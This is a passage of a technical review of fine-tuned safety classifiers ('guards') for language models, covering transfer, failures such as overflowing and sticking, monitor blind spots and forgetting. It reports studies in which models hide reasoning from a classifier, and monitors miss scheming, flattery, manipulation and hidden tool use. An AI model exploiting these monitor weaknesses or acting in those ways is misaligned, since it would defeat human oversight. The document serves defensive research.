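A second test uses about 1,500 reasoning traces collected by the evaluation group METR. In each, a model works on a biology question, and in some it also works on an unrelated maths problem while trying to hide this. The classifier has to find the traces with the hidden problem. The classifier trained on film reviews did surprisingly well, even though film reviews are unrelated to this task. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the starting model's extremely poor calibration on these traces.

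Film-review training must have changed the order of the traces when ranked by score, so calibration in the usual sense can't be the whole explanation. Martin and Roger measure performance with AUROC or a variant that covers only false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, and shifting or stretching all the scores would have left both unchanged.

One possible reason is that the untrained model expresses its judgement poorly in a single token. How strongly it favours 1 over 0 might depend on the text's length or style as well as on the answer to the question. Training on any yes-or-no question could reduce the effect of length and style. Martin and Roger's score distributions fit this explanation, because training generally separated the two classes better as well as balancing the scores.

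A classifier that improves after training on harmful content has therefore not necessarily learned more about harm. If cyber training raises an AUROC by 0.12 and training on film reviews raises it by 0.08, only the 0.04 difference is evidence that the content of the cyber data mattered. On the agent records, cyber training did clearly better than the other outside sets, so practice at answering alone is a less likely explanation there. Edman and colleagues had no unrelated task for comparison, so the gains they found on left-out hate-speech datasets could also come partly from such practice.

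### Reasoning before the verdict

Qwen3 models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. Martin and Roger trained the 8-billion-parameter model only to give one-token verdicts on cyber harm, then let it reason and give a score from 0 to 100. Its AUROC was 0.94, up from 0.84 before training. The gain could not come directly from a changed preference between the tokens 1 and 0, because the model now reasons before it writes a score.

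To see where such gains come from, Martin and Roger had the model reason about each agent record eight times. Before classification training, it mentioned the unrequested action in only some attempts. Afterwards, it mentioned the action in nearly all of them, and it gave higher scores when it did. Scores for harmless records rose slightly but stayed well below 50.

Cyber training seems to have carried over by making the model readier to judge an action as harmful, but no better at finding it. Martin and Roger asked models to summarise each record. A model trained on agent records mentioned the dangerous action more often than the untrained model did. The cyber-trained model mentioned it as often as the untrained model, but was more likely to describe it as suspicious.

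Some of the improvement may come from drawing out knowledge that the model already has. In another experiment, Martin and Roger had a model use reasoning to label the training data, trained it to give those labels in one token, and repeated the cycle five times. It performed almost as well as a model trained on the true labels, so the true labels added little that the model couldn't supply by reasoning.

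### Two ways of ignoring the question

Training on a single task also caused two failures, which Martin and Roger call overflowing and sticking. Both occur when only one part of the input changes.

| | Same question as in training | New question |
|---|---|---|
| Text like the training data | Better verdicts | Sticking: the model answers the old question |
| Different text | Overflowing: the model flags other harms too | Better verdicts on agent records |

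One model was trained on cyber conversations with a prompt specific to cyber harm. When Martin and Roger asked it whether other texts were cyberattacks, it began to flag chemical harm and misinformation.

Every harmful conversation in the classifier's training data concerned cyber harm, so "flag cyberattacks" and "flag anything harmful" fit the labels equally well. Only the prompt indicated which rule was meant. A model that had learned to recognise hacking terms would not be expected to flag misinformation, so this mistake suggests that the classifier used a broad notion of harm. Writing style could also have contributed, because the chemical conversations came from the same process as the cyber ones, whose instructions asked for detailed, step-by-step replies to harmful requests. Testing the classifier on harmless chemistry conversations with equally detailed replies would help separate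 the two explanations.

Language models probably have such a notion before anyone trains them as guards. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied it in three models that follow instructions. They wrote pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts in 11 categories, such as coding a virus that deletes files and coding a tool that backs them up. For each category c, they subtracted the average activations on the harmless prompts from those on the harmful ones to get a vector v_c. They did the same with pairs from all categories together to get a general direction g, scaled to length 1. The part specific to a category is what remains after removing the general part:

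r_c = v_c − (v_c · g) g

Park and colleagues then added r_c to the model's activations while it read a harmless instruction, and asked the model whether that instruction could cause harm. The remainders for hate and for adult content often changed the answer to yes. The remainder for malware had little or no effect, which suggests that most of what marks a malware request as harmful lies along the general direction. If Qwen3 is organised in the same way, training on cyberattacks would mostly strengthen a signal that chemical harm also activates, which would cause overflowing. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found a similar overlap in the weights that models use to write harmful replies, though recognising harm is partly a separate ability.

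The signals for different risks don't overlap completely. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect harmful content worked less well on unsafe tool use by agents, and vice versa. The gap remained when both risks came from one benchmark with a single format, and when the researchers removed the direction that separates unsafe from benign records in general. Partly separate signals would also help explain why cyber training recovered only 75% of the improvement on agent records.

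Sticking, a different problem, appeared when the prompt asked whether the user was French and the cyber-trained model still answered yes for harmful requests. The question had never changed during training, so the model could ignore it without doing worse in training. Suppose the untrained model gives "yes, the user is French" log-odds of −3 for some hacking request, and training adds 5 to the log-odds of "yes" for such requests, whatever the question. The total is then 2, so the model answers yes.

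Martin and Roger did not see this failure on the agent records, which they attribute to how much those records differ from the cyber conversations. If the failure depends on resemblance to the training data, the model seems to have become tied to that data. It could still recognise harm, since it separated harmful from harmless requests, but it was answering the wrong question. General benchmarks did not reveal the problem. The score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, was 85.4% before cyber training and 85.6% after it.

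Researchers had seen related failures in other tasks. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) describes a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers to unrelated trivia questions were "True" or "False".

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that fail on new instructions have lost the skill or are still following the old instructions. They trained models to solve a puzzle by answering "up", "down", "left" or "right", then changed the prompt so that 1 meant up, 2 meant down and so on. Success fell almost to zero. But when they scored the answers to the new prompt by the old words, success was about as high as on the original puzzle. The models could still solve the puzzle but ignored the new instructions. The same check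 would work for a guard model. If its answers to "Is the user French?" match the harm labels much better than they match the users' nationality, it is still classifying harm instead of answering the new question.

### Instruction training after classification training

Martin and Roger largely corrected both failures by training the model on ordinary instructions after the classification training. Performance on the original classification task fell only slightly. Instruction data contain many different requests, so a model that ignores the request will usually have a high loss. The correction suggests that the model had retained the information needed to distinguish cyberattacks from other harms, and mainly needed to relearn to use the question.

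The Qwen3 models wrote the replies in this instruction data themselves, before any classification training. Martin and Roger did this to avoid also teaching a new writing style. The second stage may therefore have worked partly by pulling the model back towards its original behaviour. It can't have done so completely, because most of the gains in classification survived.

The order of training matters because long replies can outweigh a one-word verdict in the loss, as long chains of reasoning did for Islam and colleagues. In one experiment, Martin and Roger used 3,000 agent records, which each contribute one token to the loss, and 200,000 instructions, whose replies average about 4,000 tokens. If the two are shuffled together, a batch of 64 examples contains about one verdict, which makes up about 1/250,000 of the loss. In a batch of verdicts alone, each verdict makes up 1/64 of the loss.

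Shuffling classification and instruction examples together diluted the effect of classification training at all three model sizes. Doing all the classification training first kept the verdicts in separate batches, and the final models performed about as well as those with no instruction training. On the 8-billion-parameter model, multiplying the loss on each verdict by 125 also reduced the dilution.

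A developer can also vary the question during classification training, so that a model that ignores it incurs a higher loss from the start. Lin and colleagues did this by replacing the four directions in each training example with random words and stating what each word meant. Success with unfamiliar instructions rose substantially, but success under the old meanings fell sharply. They tested this on puzzles, but Shieldstral's training data apply the same idea to harm by pairing one text with two different questions.

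### Weaker transfer in two other studies

Nearly all of Martin and Roger's results come from one model family. They also ran a preliminary test on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which normally reasons before it answers. When they made it give a verdict immediately, it performed near or below chance before training and improved a good deal with training. When it was allowed to reason first, the gains were small and inconsistent. Two studies of Google's Gemma models found clearer limits to transfer.

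Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, fine-tuned guard models on 85,164 conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure they had kept out of training. The prompts in the training data came from HH-RLHF, and a language model wrote replies with different levels of harmful intent. The table compares the percentage of unsafe conversations caught by a guard based on Gemma 2 9B with the percentage caught by a version of the same Gemma model that had only general instruction training and judged each conversation by written rules. Both use a threshold that flags 1% of safe conversations from the training source.

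| Test set | Fine-tuned guard | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen items from the training source | 90.8 | 50.1 |
| *Familiar prompts, new kind of reply* | | |
| Replies that try to control the user | 82.7 | 13.8 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 20.2 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 10.7 |
| *Unfamiliar prompts* | | |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 33.2 |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8 | 14.7 |
| False claims about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 1.3 |
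| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.3 |

The guard averages 31.3% over the seven held-out sets. (The published average of 38.8% includes the items from the training source.) The prompted model averages 13.6%, but almost all of the guard's advantage is on the three sets whose prompts, like its training prompts, came from HH-RLHF. On those three, the guard averages 57% and the prompted model 15%. On the other four, the guard averages 12% and the prompted model 13%.

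This pattern is evidence for source-fitting, but it is inconclusive because the held-out sets contain only unsafe conversations. They don't show whether the guard would rank insecure code above safe code, and it may have given all code low scores. Feng and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut for the tool conversations. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded and were labelled "safe", so the guard seems to have learned that tool use is safe.

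More varied training data helped on only some test sets. Feng and colleagues trained a guard on six of the seven kinds of failure and tested it on the seventh. They compared it with six guards that were each trained on one extra kind, counting a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. The single guard did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but results were similar on most sets. The comparison may understate the value of variety, because six guards that each flag 1% of safe conversations can together flag up to 6%.

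The second study, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), also involved Roger. It used almost the same method as Martin and Roger but trained Gemma 3 models to detect lies told by language models. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on unseen types, barely better than a prompted model. Adding more types of lie to the training data didn't help. Detectors transferred to lies that superficially resembled their training data. For example, a detector trained on models that denied having one ability also caught models that played chess badly on purpose, but training on factual lies didn't help with lies told in a role.

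Hopkins and colleagues warn that harm detectors may fail on new types of harm, as their lie detectors did on new types of lies. But lies are probably harder to detect, because the text of a harmful request usually shows what is wrong with it, while a lie also depends on what the speaker believes. This made their labels uncertain, and about a quarter changed when a stronger model reviewed them. Some of the failures on new types of lies may therefore come from labels that did not consistently mark lies.

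## Whether models that transfer well beforehand lose more

Fine-tuning raised held-out scores in some of the studies above and lowered them in others. How well the base model transferred before fine-tuning might explain part of the difference. A model that already recognises harm well can lose more from training on a few narrow datasets than one that recognises little, so the models that transfer best beforehand may lose the most. If so, a developer who fine-tunes the strongest available model could lose its ability to recognise harm outside the training datasets.

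A direct test would be to fine-tune many base models on the same guard data, score each on the same held-out benchmarks before and after, and relate the change to the starting score. Nobody appears to have published such a study of guard models, so the claim rests on indirect evidence. Edman and colleagues scored HIPPO's untrained baseline, but that is a single model. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models gave mixed results. The smaller one gained more on two public sets, but in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* the larger one gained more on several policies at once.

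### Three models and the same hateful memes

The closest published data concern hateful memes. In *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three models to label memes "hateful" or "benign" from their images and text, using one dataset at a time. HatefulMemes covers racist, sexist and religious hatred, HarMeme covers political memes about COVID, and MAMI covers misogyny. For the held-out scores, models trained on HarMeme were tested on HatefulMemes, and models trained on HatefulMemes were tested on HarMeme and MAMI. The scores below are AUROCs multiplied by 100.

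| Test set | Model | Before training | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset | Held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatefulMemes | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63.7 | 85.2 | 63.8 | +0.1 |
| HatefulMemes | Qwen2-VL-2B | 64.8 | 84.0 | 64.1 | −0.7 |
| HatefulMemes | Qwen2-VL-7B | 71.9 | 86.3 | 71.1 | −0.8 |
| HarMeme | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.4 | 91.4 | 61.9 | −9.5 |
| HarMeme | Qwen2-VL-2B | 61.1 | 90.2 | 61.3 | +0.2 |
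| HarMeme | Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.8 | 91.8 | 63.0 | −1.8 |
| MAMI | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.6 | 86.0 | 69.1 | +1.5 |
| MAMI | Qwen2-VL-2B | 67.2 | 77.7 | 66.4 | −0.8 |
| MAMI | Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.2 | 82.6 | 71.1 | −5.1 |

Training on the same dataset raised scores by 18.5 points on average, while training on another dataset lowered them by 1.9. On all three test sets, the model with the highest starting score lost the most. But two of the nine results, LLaVA on HarMeme and the larger Qwen model on MAMI, account for most of the loss. The other seven changes average −0.3.

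Both large losses appear in AUROC but not in accuracy. LLaVA's accuracy on HarMeme barely changed, from 48.6% to 48.5%, while its AUROC fell by 9.5 points. On MAMI, the larger Qwen model's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 61.9%, even though it ranked the memes less well. Presumably its threshold was badly placed before training, and training improved the threshold enough to outweigh the worse ranking.

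Stronger models also gained less in domain. On HatefulMemes, the model that started highest gained 14.4 points, while the other two gained 19.2 and 21.5. *Labels or Input?* (2025) reports a similar pattern on hateful memes. Fine-tuning raised the F1 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL model only from 69.1 to 71.3, while smaller models depended heavily on fine-tuning.

### The arithmetic of starting high

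Some relation between the starting score and the change is almost guaranteed. Let B be a model's base score on a held-out benchmark and F its score after fine-tuning, so that the change is F − B. If an experimenter fits a straight line across models to predict the change from B, its slope is

slope of (F − B) on B = cov(F − B, B) / var(B) = (slope of F on B) − 1

where cov is the covariance and var the variance. The −1 appears because B enters the comparison twice, once as the starting score and once, with a minus sign, inside the change. The slope is negative unless each extra point of base score survives fine-tuning as at least a full point.

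Suppose fine-tuning on the same data brings every model to 0.85. Models that start at 0.92, 0.85 and 0.78 then change by −0.07, 0 and +0.07. The strongest model loses, although it is no more fragile than the others. The table shows this case and four more, all with the same three starting scores.

| What happens | Start 0.92 | Start 0.85 | Start 0.78 | Slope of F on B | Slope of change on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
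| Full convergence | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | −1 |
| Half convergence | 0.885 | 0.85 | 0.815 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| No real change, but luck in the base scores | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 | −0.14 |
| Equal improvement under a ceiling | 0.950 | 0.899 | 0.844 | 0.76 | −0.24 |
| Reversal | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | −0.43 | −1.43 |

The correlation between B and the change is easier to misread than the slope. It is exactly −1 in both convergence rows, although the strong model keeps half of its lead in the second. If scores after fine-tuning were unrelated to scores before it but varied as much between models, the expected correlation would still be −1/√2, or about −0.71. A correlation of −0.7 by itself is therefore not evidence of fragility.

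In Mei and colleagues' data, the models kept nearly all of their differences on HatefulMemes, where the slope of F on B is 0.92. They lost more than half of them on MAMI, where the slope is 0.39, and almost all of them on HarMeme, where it is 0.03.

Convergence is different from fragility, but it still matters to developers. If the training data determine the final score, starting with a better base model won't improve results on held-out material, and a model that already scores above that level will do better there without fine-tuning.

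### Noise, ceilings and true reversals

Every base score includes some sampling error. With 200 unsafe and 200 safe items, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.02. A model whose base score came out 0.01 too high will seem to lose 0.01 on the next test, even if fine-tuning did nothing.

The wording of the prompt is another source of chance in an untuned model's results. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) reworded the question for seven models on two benchmarks without changing the task, and found the scores from any single prompt unstable. Inputs whose scores varied more between wordings were misclassified more often. A base model that happened to get a suitable prompt would look strong before fine-tuning and then seem to lose that strength.

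To test whether noise explains the slope, an experimenter can split the benchmark, measure B on one half of the items and measure the change on the other half. Chance effects from the choice of items in the first half then can't affect the measured change. If the slope came only from the choice of items, it should disappear. A real slope should remain but shrink somewhat, because B is still an imperfect measure. Each half also needs its own prompt wording, because the same wording would help or hurt a model on both halves.

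Convergence would narrow the spread of the models' scores, whereas noise of the same size before and after fine-tuning would leave it about the same. In the meme data, the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 10.3 points to 1.7 on HarMeme and from 9.0 to 4.7 on MAMI, but only from 8.2 to 7.3 on HatefulMemes. This makes convergence more plausible than noise alone on the first two. A further test would be to fine-tune the models on different data. If the training data determine where the models end up, the level they converge to should change for all of them.

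A ceiling limits how much a strong model can gain, but it cannot make the model lose. To remove its effect, an experimenter can add harder items or convert AUROC to a scale with no upper limit. One such scale is the distance between the average scores of safe and unsafe items, in standard deviations:

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

where z is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. (The formula assumes bell-shaped scores with equal spread in both classes.) In the ceiling row of the table, all three models gain the same 0.34 on this scale, so the apparent disadvantage of the strong model disappears.

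Better base models would make worse guards only if fine-tuning reversed their ranking. The slope of F on B would have to be clearly below zero, and the new ranking would have to hold on fresh items and across training runs with different random seeds. The meme data contain one reversal, on HarMeme, where LLaVA started 6.6 points ahead of the larger Qwen model and finished 1.1 points behind it. That is too little evidence to support a general conclusion.

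All of these tests need many models. With eight models, a correlation of −0.7 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.94 to 0.01. With three, the usual formula gives no interval. Several sizes of the same model also provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

### Guards built on strong models

Further training does not always make a strong guard much worse. *UniGuard* (2026) started from the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, and trained it to also judge agent records and follow written policies. Average F1 on eight benchmarks of ordinary prompts and replies fell by 0.35 points, and no benchmark moved by more than about one point. Qwen3Guard's original training had already covered judging prompts and replies, so this is a mild test, but a model could still have lost much more.

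The breadth of the fine-tuning data may matter more than the starting score. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) fine-tuned a 322-million-parameter model on formal questions about legal compliance. False alarms on that material fell from 35.7% to 0.4%. On the Chinese version of SafetyBench, a broader safety test, overall accuracy fell from 60.3% to 56.8%. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 65.3% on illegal activities, which resemble the training data, but fell from 55.3% to 46.7% on offensive language. Rehearsal, which mixes broader examples into the training, raised overall accuracy to 65.1% and left the false alarm rate at 0.4%. Both runs started from the same model, so its strength can't explain why overall accuracy fell in one and rose in the other.

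Two comparisons of released guards suggest that a strong base model generally remains an advantage. *SEA-Guard* (2026) trained guards for Southeast Asian languages on text alone and tested them on images with text. The guard built on Gemma 3 12B did worse than expected for its size, which *SEA-Guard* attributes to a weaker base model, but it still outscored that base model on all of these benchmarks. *TRACE* (2026) found that guards built on Qwen models generally detected unsafe content better than guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. Those guards also differ in their training data, so the base model may not fully explain the difference.

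Both results are compatible with partial convergence, in which a strong model loses some of its lead but still finishes ahead, and neither fits a reversal.

### Feature distortion, weight averaging and LoRA

Work on image classifiers supplied a reason to expect strong models to lose more. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained model: updating all of its weights, and training only a new output layer. Across ten datasets, updating everything gave about 2 points more accuracy on familiar kinds of images and about 7 points less on unfamiliar ones. They explained the loss as feature distortion:

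1. The new output layer starts with random weights, so its first errors are large.
2. Training reduces those errors partly by changing the model's features, its internal description of an image.
3. Features that the training images barely use stay as they were.
4. The output layer adapts to the changed features, and then fits poorly when an unfamiliar image activates the unchanged ones.

They proved a version of this for a simple two-layer network. Updating the whole network did worse than training only the output layer when the pretrained features were good and the new images differed greatly from the training images. Their remedy was to train the output layer first, then the whole model.

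The theory applies most directly to encoders that receive a new output layer, such as those Alderete and colleagues trained. A guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" uses output weights it already has, so its first errors should be smaller. The loss is even a reason to expect the opposite of the claim, because a base model that already agrees with the labels makes smaller errors and should change less than a weak one. A strong model would change a lot only if its generally good judgements conflicted with the training sources' labelling rules.

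The length of training also matters. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) measured how far a model's accuracy on unfamiliar images exceeded the level predicted from its accuracy on familiar ones. This advantage rose and then declined during fine-tuning. Szczepaniak and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a text guard, whose false alarms on Wikipedia rose with each additional pass through the data.

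Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models*, found a simple way to recover some of the loss. They averaged each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

new weight = (1 − α) × base weight + α × fine-tuned weight

With the image model CLIP, this averaging raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods on unfamiliar variants of the ImageNet photo collection, and by 1.6 points on ImageNet itself. Shieldstral's developers later used the same kind of averaging to merge their trained models with the ordinary Ministral.

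In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models on programming and mathematics. LoRA usually learned the new subject less well than full fine-tuning but kept more of the model's other abilities. Alderete and colleagues found that LoRA did not protect their small guards from forgetting, at least at the learning rates they used. *RL's Razor* (2025) may explain why the results vary. It found that models forgot more the further their outputs on the new task moved from the base model's. If that explanation is right, LoRA protects a model only when it moves those outputs less than full fine-tuning does.

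Studies of model size disagree about whether stronger models forget more. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) found that forgetting worsened as models grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters, and suggested that the larger models lost more because they performed better to begin with. This is a more general form of the claim about guards, and the same arithmetic applies. *RL's Razor* found that larger models started with better general abilities but faced the same trade-off as smaller ones. Models of every size had to lose a good deal of their performance on other tasks to reach high accuracy on science questions.

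### What base models already know about harm

Fine-tuning can damage base transfer only if the base model's activations already distinguish harmful from harmless content. This is possible even in quite small models. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* studies models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, some without instruction training. The best method of fitting a direction in the activations reached an average AUROC of 0.982, and a method based on angles reached 0.962. With the best method, AUROC differed by at most 0.013 between the base, instruction-trained and refusal-removed versions of a model.

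The best directions outperform released guards by a larger margin at strict thresholds. With 1% of harmless prompts flagged, the best directions caught 80% of the harmful ones on average. A released guard with 9 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 on the same prompts but caught only 30%. Its policy may be narrower than the benchmarks' definition of harm, so some of the prompts it missed may be ones its policy allows.

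These AUROCs probably overstate how well the models recognise harmful requests. The directions came from AdvBench requests and Alpaca instructions, whose style alone helps a lot in telling them apart. Nearly all the AdvBench requests ended with a full stop and most Alpaca instructions did not, so final punctuation had to be removed before the experiment began. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) makes a stricter comparison. In one of its tests, a classifier that used only words reached an AUROC of 0.813. Probes on base models beat the highest word-only score by at least 0.061, and safety training added between 0.026 and 0.043. The base models evidently had most of the information before they were trained to refuse.

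A study published in June 2026 examined a security classifier that judges whether computer commands are malicious, along with the general model it was fine-tuned from. The classifier made its decisions using a pathway that already existed in the base model. Fine-tuning had narrowed that pathway to particular tokens that often appear in malicious commands. The classifier did better than the base model on ordinary test items but missed some disguised commands that the base model caught. This is one classifier in a neighbouring field, but it shows how a model can improve in its own domain and transfer less well while keeping the underlying pathway.

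### GLiNER Guard on sentiment and banking questions

In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) measured what a base model gained and lost from fine-tuning. The base model was GLiNER2 Multi, a 209-million-parameter encoder that scores a text against whatever labels the user supplies. They fine-tuned it on about 444,000 examples of safety classification, personal-data detection and related tasks, and named the result GLiNER Guard Omni. The table gives F1 for the safety tests and accuracy for the last two tests, neither of which appeared in the training data.

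| Test | GLiNER2 Multi | GLiNER Guard Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0, prompts | 71.4 | 79.8 |
| Aegis 2.0, replies | 75.7 | 74.6 |
| StrongReject, harmful requests | 95.7 | 99.7 |
| PolyGuard, prompts | 60.3 | 71.7 |
| PolyGuard, replies | 29.9 | 58.9 |
| SST-2, positive or negative sentiment | 86 | 74 |
| Banking77, intent of bank customers | 70 | 59 |

The average of the five safety scores rose from 66.6 to 76.9. More than half of the gain came from PolyGuard's replies, where the base model had been weakest. Minko and colleagues trained on the training splits of public datasets, so some of these safety tests may be in-domain.

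The model lost 12 points on sentiment (SST-2) and 11 on banking questions (Banking77). Random guessing would score 50 on SST-2 and about 1 on Banking77, so the model kept two thirds of its margin over guessing on SST-2 and about 84% on Banking77. GLiNER2 scores the labels directly instead of generating text, so a forgotten answer format can't be the cause, although a bias towards some labels could be. The training examples included labels for tone and intent, but this related training didn't prevent the loss.

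Both tests measure general ability rather than how well harm detection transfers. They show that training a guard model can weaken abilities the base model had, but because they cover only one base model, they cannot show whether a stronger one would have lost more.

### Granite Guardian after 2,000 harmless instructions

One study, *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026), reports something like a reversal among guards. The researchers further trained three released guards on 2,000 ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, none about safety. They used LoRA on a compressed copy of each model and made three passes through the data. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for keywords that indicate a refusal.

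| Guard | Refusals before | Refusals after | Neither refusal nor compliance, before | Neither, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 65% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 90% | 75% |

Granite Guardian started with the highest score of the guards and finished with the lowest. Hossain and colleagues propose that specialised guards concentrate their knowledge of harm in a few directions of their activations, which makes them efficient but brittle. On this view, Granite Guardian collapsed because its knowledge was the most concentrated.

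The behavioural test can't support that conclusion. The final scores differ by only one to three prompts out of 20. The test also scored guards by looking for refusal keywords, which is strange because a guard's job is to give a verdict. Llama Guard 3 normally answers "safe" or "unsafe", yet this method left 90% of its outputs unclassified before any further training and recorded an improvement afterwards. The test included no harmless prompts, so it couldn't show whether any guard could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

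Forgetting the answer format would produce the same collapse. Alpaca trains a model to carry out instructions, so a guard fine-tuned on it learns to write an answer instead of a verdict. This lowers M, the total probability of the two verdict words in the loss given earlier, but may not change the preference between them. WildGuard's results suggest that this happened. Its refusals dropped from 35% to 5%, but a measure of how well its activations separated harmful from harmless prompts rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. It also behaved more like a chatbot. Llama Guard 3 classified 17.1% of its outputs on four sets of harmful prompts as successful attacks, up from 9.2%.

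*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists earlier studies that reached similar conclusions about ordinary language models and attributed the damage to lost instruction-following or to the model misjudging which task the user wants. Judging the damage from written output is risky. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) warns that fine-tuned models can write incoherent answers that mislead safety judges. It also found that a Llama model looked safer on one benchmark and less safe on another after being trained on mathematics.

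A much larger experiment on chat models tested separately whether a model represents a request as harmful and whether it refuses the request. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to detect harmful requests in eight models. They then applied the probes unchanged to 138 versions of those models fine-tuned on harmless data, including Alpaca. At the end of the user's request, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.9987 in every version, even one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

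The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the start of the answer, where harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side. In the models whose refusals had weakened, the old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at that point, although the probe still ranked the two kinds almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.981). Models whose compliance with harmful requests had risen more tended to keep less separation there (a rank correlation of −0.87). The harmful and harmless requests were easy to separate because they came from different datasets, and the probes were weaker on requests from unseen sources, but the comparison before and after training held on those too.

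Granite Guardian's activations look different from this. Hossain and colleagues report that the distance between its average activations for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to 0.00 after training. The separation measure and two measures of similarity to the original activations were also 0.00. A model that had lost only its representation of harm would still process the prompts' other differences, such as subject and length, which would normally keep the two averages at least slightly apart.

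All four values would be zero if the recorded activations were zero. A numerical fault in training or measurement could cause this, for instance if activations became invalid numbers and the software replaced them with zeros. The training was also mild, at about 190 updates. Cao and colleagues trained for 200 updates at a learning rate ten times higher, and none of their LoRA models showed this effect. Hossain and colleagues did prevent the collapse by adding a penalty for moving the activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts, and the guard then refused 75% of the 20 prompts. The penalty could have protected the guard's idea of harm, but it could equally have kept training numerically stable.

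Anyone with the collapsed weights could check which of these happened. If the activations are valid, they could then compare the logits of Granite Guardian's two verdict words on a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts. An AUROC close to the original model's would mean that the guard had lost only its ability to answer in the required format. If the AUROC fell to 0.5, and a new probe trained on the activations did no better, the guard would have lost the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts.
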